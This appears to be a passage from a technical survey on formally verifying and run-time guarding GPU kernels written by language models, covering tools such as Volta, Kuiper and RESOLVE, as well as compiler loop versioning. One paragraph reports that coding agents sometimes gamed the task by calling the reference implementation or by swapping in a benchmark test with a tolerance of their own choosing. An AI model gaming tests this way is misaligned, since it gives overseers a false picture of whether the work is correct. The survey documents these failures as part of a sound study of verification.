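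VerCors tracks permissions to read and write memory. Each memory location has one unit of permission, which threads can divide among themselves. A thread needs some fraction of the unit to read the location and the whole unit to write to it, so two threads can never write to the same location at the same time.

The method proved 74 of 100 kernels safe in this sense, all written by Claude Sonnet 4 for KernelBench's first level. Proofs for another 17 failed because the solver was unstable, so whether it found a proof depended on small, irrelevant changes to a formula. Chatterjee and colleagues traced one of these failures to correct code and completed the proof by adding a hint by hand. For the other nine, the model never found suitable annotations. A failed proof is therefore weak evidence that a kernel is wrong.

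ProofWright prompts the model for the weakest precondition but doesn't check that the model has found it. The model often fixes a dimension to make the proof easier, for example by requiring exactly 256 threads per block. Such a requirement makes an assumption visible but may exclude launches that would work. Alive-Infer looks for cases that its precondition excludes unnecessarily, whereas ProofWright only checks that the precondition can be satisfied.

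A kernel in the same study shows how much the exact condition matters. GPT-4.1 wrote it to compute the sigmoid of N numbers, with each thread handling four. If N is not a multiple of 4, up to three numbers are left over, and the first thread of every block enters a loop to process them. Chatterjee and colleagues describe this as a race between blocks.

In the printed code, however, each block starts that loop at its block number times the number of threads per block. With 256 threads, block 1 would start at the 257th leftover number, but there are at most three, so only block 0 processes any. Two blocks can race only if there are more leftover numbers than threads in a block, which requires blocks of one or two threads. Requiring N to be a multiple of 4 would prevent the race but would also exclude three out of every four sizes, even though the race can't occur at any of them with blocks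 of three or more threads.

A kernel can be free of races and still compute wrong answers, so ProofWright also translates the PyTorch reference into a mathematical definition and tries to prove that the kernel computes the same function. This succeeded for 14 of the 100 kernels, all simple ones in which each thread computes one output from the matching input. For three more, it completed the first of two parts of the proof. It could not handle sums or other operations that combine the work of several threads.

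### Comparing two kernels as formulas

Volta, the tool that *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* introduces, needs no annotations. It takes a reference kernel and an optimized kernel in PTX, NVIDIA's assembly language, and runs both with symbols in place of the input numbers. This produces a formula for each output. For a softmax over four numbers, the simple kernel's first output is

$$\frac{e^{x_0}}{e^{x_0}+e^{x_1}+e^{x_2}+e^{x_3}}$$

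FlashAttention, a widely used fast method for attention, uses a version that keeps a running maximum and rescales its total whenever a larger number appears. This version's formula is much longer, but Volta can reduce both formulas to a common form and show that they are equal for all real inputs.

Threads can run in many different orders, but Volta tries only one. It records every access to shared memory and stops if two accesses conflict without a barrier between them. If it finds no such conflict, a theorem guarantees that every other order gives the same formulas. The proof assistant Agda has checked the theorem's central lemma.

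*Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* reports proofs for a convolution that a language model had optimized over 13 rounds until it ran about 1.8 times as fast as PyTorch's. Volta also verified three matrix multiplications by Claude Code and several versions of attention. Solving the equations took less than three minutes in every case.

A proof over all real inputs rules out many assumptions about values. GPT-5.5's ReLU kernel, which returns its input unchanged at the benchmark's shape, would fail such a proof because x and max(x, 0) are different formulas. The proof can still depend on assumptions about size. Volta requires the array sizes and the number of threads in advance, so a proof for 4096×4096 matrices does not cover 4095×4095 matrices. This limit is at least explicit, because the user has to supply the sizes.

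The experiments also compared only the first block of each kernel. This is reasonable when all blocks run the same code on different parts of the data, but it would miss the fault in the textbook matrix multiplication even at 1000×1000, because the program launches too few blocks but the first one still fills its 1,024 cells correctly.

### Sizes and layouts in the type of a kernel

Kuiper is a language for GPU programs in which a kernel's types and specification state its assumptions. It builds on F*, a language whose types can include mathematical statements, and it translates programs to CUDA after checking them. Martínez and Sorensen print a slightly simplified Kuiper version of their textbook matrix multiplication. The conditions missing from the CUDA code appear in it as follows:

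| Condition the CUDA code leaves out | Where the Kuiper version states it |
|---|---|
| The matrices are in GPU memory | The launching function accepts only the type `gpu_matrix` |
| The dimensions are correct | The types of A, B and C contain m×k, k×n and m×n |
| The matrices are stored row by row | Each type names a layout, and the kernel works with any layout |
| The threads cover every cell of C | A proof must connect the individual threads to the whole matrix |

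The last row concerns the rounding error in the number of blocks. Each thread receives permission to write one cell of C and guarantees that the cell will hold the right dot product. The launching function guarantees that all of C will equal the product of A and B. To derive the second guarantee from the first, the programmer has to prove that the threads' cells together make up the matrix. They do in the printed launching function, which takes 1024×1024 matrices. With 1000×1000 matrices and 976 blocks, no thread would write the last 576 cells, and the proof would fail.

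The proof for the kernel itself holds for any layout and number type, so programmers can change these without redoing the proof. Volta, by contrast, needs a new proof for every size.

Martínez and Sorensen used agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 to write Kuiper kernels for all 100 tasks in KernelBench's first level. The agents first wrote and tested each kernel, and could leave gaps in the proofs. They then wrote a specification and completed the proof, using the verifier's error messages to find what was missing. All 100 kernels passed both the verifier and KernelBench's tests.

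People still reviewed every solution, helped design the shared library and gave guidance when the agents got stuck. Once the library existed, each new task took only about 60 to 150 lines.

Some of the agents' early solutions also avoided the task by calling the PyTorch reference or by replacing the benchmark's test with one whose tolerance the agent had chosen. Martínez and Sorensen banned these tricks in writing and scanned the final code for `admit`, a command that makes the verifier accept a statement without proof. A few technical lemmas about which parts of the GPU can use a resource still lack proofs, and small pieces of unverified CPU code connect the kernels to the benchmark.

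### Proving a simplified copy

The fastest kernels use hardware features that Kuiper and Volta don't yet model. Vedadi Gargary, Ebner and colleagues (2026), in *RESOLVE*, get around this by proving something about a simpler program. Their method has three stages:

1. They run the kernel repeatedly on the same input while delaying some of its memory accesses. If the output changes by even one bit, the result depends on timing and the kernel fails.
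2. An agent rewrites the kernel and the reference with as little parallel machinery as possible. Each simplified program must give exactly the same bits as its original on every test.
3. Agents translate both simplified programs into Kuiper and prove that they satisfy the same specification. An agent writes this specification from the reference alone, so a faulty kernel can't influence it.

All the KernelBench kernels examined had already passed the benchmark's tests, yet the method found two that were wrong. It also found four previously unreported problems in "mega-kernels", which run an entire model in one launch. At least two of these problems were clear bugs.

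Comparing outputs bit for bit avoids having to choose a tolerance, but only tests connect the original kernel to the simplified version used in the proof. Suppose a kernel has a faulty branch for an input value that none of the tests contain. The agent could leave that branch out of the simplified version, the bits would match on every test, and the proof would succeed. Vedadi Gargary and colleagues reduce this risk by drawing inputs from ten families of distributions, including extreme and awkward values. They also assume that array shapes are fixed, so the result doesn't extend to other sizes.

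### What a proof leaves out

Proofs about real numbers ignore rounding and overflow. Volta correctly shows that the simple softmax and the FlashAttention version are the same function. But only the simple version overflows on 32-bit inputs above about 88, so it still depends on the hidden assumption that no input is larger than that. Volta also treats conversions between number formats as having no effect, so its equations would not show that a 16-bit running total of 0.25s stops increasing at 512.

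Most of the Kuiper kernels have the same limitation. For simple operations such as ReLU, the specification requires the exact floating-point result. Martínez and Sorensen count 14 such tasks, although their task list marks 22. The other specifications require only that the result approximate the correct real number, and they set no limit on the error. In the matrix-vector task, the left-to-right sum that KernelBench rejected satisfies the same specification as the Kahan sum that it accepted. ProofWright's mathematical definitions mostly use integers or real numbers, so they don't describe floating-point behaviour either.

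A proof also depends on its model of the hardware. NVIDIA once published a tutorial with seven versions of a kernel that adds up an array. The last three leave out barriers because they assume that the 32 threads of a *warp*, the group that the hardware schedules together, advance in step. NVIDIA later withdrew support for this style. Volta's model doesn't include that guarantee, so Volta reports races in all three. A model that included guarantees the hardware doesn't provide would instead let faulty kernels through.

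Even experts may not have written down what the hardware guarantees. Threads in a warp can exchange values through special instructions, but which threads take part depends on the branches they took and on how the hardware schedules them. *WarpDRF* (Chen, Cogumbreiro and colleagues, 2026) turns programmers' informal understanding of this into a precise rule. In its strictest form, every thread in the warp has to take part in each such instruction, and synchronization has to order any conflicting memory accesses.

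They then generated 10,000 test programs for each of three versions of the rule and ran them on 16 combinations of device and programming interface. The strictest version held on all 16 combinations. This is good evidence about those devices, but only testing supports the link between the model and the hardware.

Chen and colleagues also checked the 95 kernels that use these instructions in llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models. They found that 77 follow the strict rule. The other 18 share four code patterns that are faulty either always or for certain inputs, and three kernels contained previously unreported races.

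None of these proofs covers speed. Most of the kernels that failed to transfer to the held-out settings in Gallego's searches, including GPT-5.5's Fourier transform, lost their speedup but still gave correct results, so an equivalence proof would not have ruled them out. The verified Kuiper kernels are slower than hand-tuned CUDA.

Finally, the specification can be wrong. ProofWright's mathematical definition of ReLU is (x + |x|)/2, which is correct. A language model then translated it into a condition for VerCors, and the printed condition is x + |x|/2, without the brackets. The printed kernel computes the same expression, which gives 3 for an input of 2, where ReLU gives 2. The missing brackets may be a misprint, since Chatterjee and colleagues say they checked these translations by hand. A verifier could not have caught the mistake, because it only compares the kernel with the condition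 it receives, but running the kernel once on an input of 2 would have revealed it.

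## Checking assumptions while the program runs

A proved precondition is useful only if it holds when the program runs, and often the caller can't promise that. The program can then test the precondition itself and fall back on the reference when the test fails:

```c
if (precondition(x))
    return optimized(x);
else
    return reference(x);
```

This guarded program matches the reference on every input, provided that the precondition is right and that testing it has no side effects. The drawback is the time the test takes. If the check takes time c, the optimized version f and the reference s, and the precondition holds in a fraction p of calls, the expected time is

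$$T = c + p f + (1-p)\,s$$

The guard pays if T is less than s, which means

$$p > \frac{c}{s-f}$$

Suppose the reference takes 100 microseconds and the check takes 4.

| Speedup of the optimized version | Time saved when the check succeeds (µs) | Guard pays if p exceeds | Overall speedup at p = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.03 | 2.9 | never | 0.99 |
| 1.05 | 4.8 | 84% | 1.00 |
| 1.3 | 23.1 | 17% | 1.20 |
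| 1.5 | 33.3 | 12% | 1.35 |
| 2 | 50.0 | 8% | 1.69 |

A large speedup can justify a guard whose precondition rarely holds. A small one needs a nearly free check.

### Two versions of a loop

When a compiler applies this construction to a loop, it is called *loop versioning*. *Assumption Tracking for Optimistic Optimizations* (Doerfert, Grosser and Pop, 2015) describes how Polly, a loop optimizer for LLVM, does this. Polly models loops as sets of linear inequalities over whole numbers, which lets it reorder, split and parallelize them. The model is accurate only under certain conditions, for example that arrays don't overlap, integers don't overflow and indices stay within bounds. Polly often can't establish these conditions from the source code, so it assumes them and records each assumption.

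*Applicable and Sound Polyhedral Optimization of Low-Level Programs* (Doerfert, 2018) shows how to combine the records into one check. In a simplified version of its example, two nested loops fill a table `t` with R rows and C columns. The row index `j` runs from 0 to `size[0]` and the column index `i` from 0 to `size[1]`, and the program computes the loop limits as `size[0] + 1` and `size[1] + 1`.

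| Assumption | What must be true during the loops | What the program tests beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| No overflow | Adding 1 to either size gives the true sum | Neither size is the largest possible integer |
| Indices in bounds | j < R and i < C in every round | `size[0] + 1` ≤ R and `size[1] + 1` ≤ C |
| No overlap | No write to t changes `size` | The written part of t lies entirely before or after `size` |

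The tests in the last column don't contain i or j, so the program can run them once, before the loops start. Polly joins them with "and" and removes redundant conditions. For instance, it reduces "N ≥ 0, and N − 2 > 0, and either N > 1 or N < 0" to N > 2. It also drops conditions that could fail only if the program executes undefined behaviour, so the guard doesn't protect against undefined behaviour. The simplification also shortened compile time for the LINPACK benchmark, which compiled in under three seconds with it and had not finished after 500 seconds without it.

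Sometimes the exact condition is too long to be worth testing, so Polly uses a stricter one. For example, if a loop processes five elements at a time, the exact test for overlap between arrays involves the remainder of a division by 5. The stricter test avoids the division by requiring up to four unused elements between the arrays. It may reject a few harmless cases, but Doerfert saw no check fail for this reason.

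The guard's own arithmetic can also overflow. In one example, Doerfert and colleagues take a loop that checks every array access against the array's size and replace these checks with a single test before the loop, (3N)/2 ≤ size. If N is a billion, 3N doesn't fit into a signed 32-bit integer and typically wraps around to a negative number. The test then succeeds even for an array of ten elements, although the loop needs almost 1.5 billion. Polly therefore records whether any step of the guard overflowed and, if so, runs the original loop.

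In hmmer, a protein-analysis program from the SPEC 2006 benchmarks, the main loop fills three arrays. Each entry of one array depends on the previous entry, which stops the compiler from *vectorizing* the loop (computing several entries with one instruction). Doerfert and colleagues report a speedup of up to 30% from computing one of the other arrays in a separate, vectorized loop, and up to 50% from doing this for both. The split is valid only if the arrays don't overlap, so the program must check this at run time.

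They also report a sequential speedup of 6.5 times for blackscholes, the financial model in which Schulte's evolutionary search found a way to skip the repeated calculation. Polly apparently skips the repetitions too, but it must first rule out overlapping arrays and function calls with side effects.

In Doerfert's measurements, the checks never took more than 4% of a program's running time. They failed in 10.7% of loop executions in SPEC 2000, 1.7% in LLVM's test suite and 0.3% in SPEC 2006. The 4% and 90% in the table of speedups are therefore close to the worst averages observed, though a check can take a larger share of a single short loop's running time.

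Nearly all the failures in SPEC 2006 came from one piece of code in gcc, which received the same pointer for two arguments. The optimized version would have been correct there, but the check was too strict to allow it, so the program only lost the speedup. There were six other failures in about 5.2 million checks. Programmers evidently keep to most of these unwritten conditions, at least in benchmarks. Polly also rejected up to 7% of candidate loop regions because they had too many possible overlaps to test.

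### Returning to unoptimized code

A *just-in-time compiler* translates a program while it runs, so it can observe which types and values actually occur. *Correctness of Speculative Optimizations with Dynamic Deoptimization* (Flückiger, Scherer and colleagues, 2017) describes a short JavaScript loop that shifts the elements of an array. JavaScript variables can hold values of any type, so without optimization each iteration takes 210 instructions, most of them to determine what `+` or an array access means for the current values. If the compiler can assume that the values are integers, each iteration takes 13 instructions.

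An assumption of this kind can fail halfway through the loop, for example when the array turns out to have a missing element. The program then has to continue from the same point in the unoptimized code, which is called *deoptimization*. If it started that code from the beginning, it would move some elements twice.

Flückiger and colleagues model it with an `assume` instruction, which lists the conditions, where to continue in the slower version if a condition fails, and how to compute that version's variables. In the array example, the optimizer removed the variable j from the fast version, but the slow version still uses it, so the instruction specifies that j is i + 1. If the compiler has merged one function into another, the instruction also specifies how to reconstruct the missing function call.

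They require two things of every optimized version:

- It must behave like the original version.
- Switching to the original at any `assume` must be correct even when the conditions hold.

Without the second requirement, some faults would stay hidden. Suppose a function prints its argument x, and the recipe in its optimized version wrongly sets x to 42. If the condition is always true, the program never uses the recipe and every test passes. Adding another condition to the same `assume` could then expose the error. Under the requirement, a compiler can safely add conditions, and it can move one from inside a loop to an earlier `assume` so that the program tests it only once. Flückiger and colleagues prove that these changes and several standard optimizations are correct for a small model language. They did not build a new compiler, but developers of V8, Google's JavaScript engine, confirmed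 that the arguments also apply to it.

HotSpot, the standard Java virtual machine, does something similar for array bounds. *Loop Predication* (Fang, 2010) reports that HotSpot's optimizing compiler moves bounds checks from inside a loop to its entry, where a failed check triggers an "uncommon trap" that leaves the optimized code.

Some assumptions need no test during normal execution. Most Java implementations assume that no class overrides a given method until they load one that does. They check each class as it loads and, if it breaks the assumption, discard the code that relied on it. This works because only loading a class can make the assumption false, and the virtual machine controls class loading.

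Deoptimization also changes the break-even point. If returning to the slow version costs an extra d, the guard pays when

$$p > \frac{c+d}{s+d-f}$$

For 1,000 rounds of the JavaScript loop, s is 210,000 instructions and f is 13,000. If the check were negligible and deoptimization added no instructions, almost any p would be high enough. If deoptimization added 100,000 instructions, p would have to exceed 34%. The `assume` instructions also have a less obvious drawback, since they keep variables alive for the recipe and prevent the optimizer from moving writes across them.

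### Kernels with declared conditions

Guards suit GPU kernels when the condition concerns array shapes. The CPU knows the shapes before it launches a kernel, and comparing a few integers takes far less time than the launch. Checks inside the kernel add more time. *Fearless Concurrency on the GPU* (2026) reports that they slowed two kernels by 17% to 22%. The paper's compiler moves checks to the launch where it can. In one attention kernel, compiling for fixed tile sizes settled three of the nine conditions, two became launch checks, and the checks for the other four moved out of an inner loop that runs 256 times. A failed launch check returns an error, so the caller has to supply the fallback.

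Zhang and colleagues argue that specialization to a shape is the main reason handwritten kernels beat general library routines. A shape guard keeps this advantage and makes the assumed shape explicit. Supporting all shapes instead can make code slower. In *DLCB*, Collins, Brandon and colleagues (2026) tested NVIDIA's neural network compiler, DLCB, on image models in two modes. The static mode compiles separate code for each combination of shapes and reuses it only for that combination. It ran at 1.10 times the speed of ordinary PyTorch. The dynamic mode compiles once for all sizes and ran at 0.92 times PyTorch's speed, so it took about 20% longer than the static mode.

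Dynamic kernels, which are compiled without known array sizes, check at run time whether they can use vectorized memory access. The last dimension of every array must be divisible by the vector width, and its elements must be adjacent in memory. Otherwise, the kernel processes one element at a time. Collins and colleagues check only one width because more checks would add overhead, but the models often needed a different width, so vectorized access frequently went unused. Unknown sizes also slow the kernels because the compiler has to leave in slow integer divisions and can't choose the best memory layout.

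Compiling took a median of 0.84 seconds. If a model takes 5 milliseconds per run in dynamic mode, the static version saves about 0.8 milliseconds per run, so a new shape has to occur about a thousand times before the time saved makes up for the time spent compiling.

Some systems now attach guards to kernels written by language models. *Kernel Forge* (Brodsky, Kashmira and colleagues, 2026) records the operations a PyTorch model performs on example inputs and has Claude Opus 4.7 write a CUDA kernel for each. The exported package uses a kernel only for calls compatible with the recorded ones, and only if the kernel matched PyTorch's outputs and ran faster. Otherwise, it calls PyTorch.

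Of the 33 operators with reported results, 14 had a generated kernel faster than PyTorch's. The fallback prevented serious slowdowns for other operators. In the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, attention took 27% of the measured time, and its generated kernel ran at 0.021 times PyTorch's speed. Linear layers took 53%, and their kernel ran at about half PyTorch's speed. Using just these two kernels would have made the measured part of the model about 14 times slower.

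This guard checks for unfamiliar shapes, number formats and layouts, but not unfamiliar values. Brodsky and colleagues acknowledge that a kernel may be wrong outside the recorded cases. GPT-5.5's ReLU kernel, which returns its input unchanged at one shape, would pass such a guard if the recorded inputs contained no negative numbers.

A kernel can also include its operating conditions. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) proposes a language for declaring them, such as "all sizes that are multiples of 16", and requires tests at declared sizes that the benchmark didn't use. *CrossTL* (2025), a system that translates GPU programs between languages, writes the conditions into the translated program. Before each launch, its loader checks them against the actual thread counts, array sizes, overlaps and scalar inputs, and refuses to run the program if any condition isn't met. It doesn't check index ranges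 that the caller guarantees, but it lists them in a report as assumptions.

### Where guards fail

*The check can take as much time as it saves.* A guard for GPT-5.5's ReLU kernel would have to check every number. ReLU reads and writes each number once, so a check that only reads them takes roughly half as long. Returning the input unchanged takes almost no time, so by the formula the guard saves time only if more than half of all inputs contain no negative number. For a softmax kernel that skips subtracting the row's maximum, the guard would have to confirm that no input exceeds about 88. The obvious way is to find the maximum, which is the work the kernel was meant to avoid.

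Testing exactly how a large input is distributed is slow, but a sample may be enough if the distribution affects only speed. Gemini's bucket-scatter kernel slowed down when one of 65,536 buckets received 38% of the points. Among 100 randomly chosen points, about 38 would fall into that bucket, whereas if the data were evenly spread, even two would rarely share a bucket. A wrong guess would only make the program slower. A sample can't ensure correctness, because it could miss a single negative number, which is enough to make the ReLU kernel's output wrong.

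*The program may be unable to observe the condition.* Thompson's tone discriminator had no thermometer, and a packing rule can't count items that haven't arrived. A test before the launch can't predict the order in which the blocks of KernelBenchX's averaging kernel will run, but the programmer can enforce the right order there by clearing the total in a separate, earlier launch.

A guard in C also has to come before the operation it protects, unlike the null-pointer check in the TUN driver.

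*Developers may not know about the condition.* *An Empirical Study of Issues in GPU Kernel Libraries for LLM Systems* (Gao, Bi and colleagues, 2026) examined 300 resolved problem reports from seven libraries. These libraries typically check a call's inputs before choosing a kernel, but the checks cover only the requirements their developers knew about. An attention kernel in the library xFormers stored the number of remaining columns in a signed 16-bit variable, which can't exceed 32,767. Longer inputs produced NaNs, which could turn generated images black. A single comparison would have caught this, but once the developers knew the cause, they could widen the variable instead.

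Another library, FlashInfer, has a kernel that picks the next word for a language model. The kernel passed the same variable as input and output to a routine that requires separate ones, and it occasionally returned words that don't exist. The maintainer couldn't reproduce the fault at first because only some versions of CUDA used a routine with that restriction.

Gao and colleagues say that problems with memory layout, memory access, kernel selection and resource calculations often involve unstated requirements. They recommend turning these requirements into checks that run before each launch and report both the expected and the supplied values. The four categories account for 35 of the 300 reports, or 12%, but not all of these would have needed a new check. In one, an existing check in NVIDIA's CUTLASS library was too strict and rejected a combination of number formats that the hardware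 supports. There was no fallback, so the program didn't compile.

The fallback can also be wrong if the search wrote it. Both of Gallego's kernels that gave wrong results on held-out settings failed in code the search had never run. A guard that falls back to the original reference avoids this risk, but it still can't detect violations of conditions it doesn't test.
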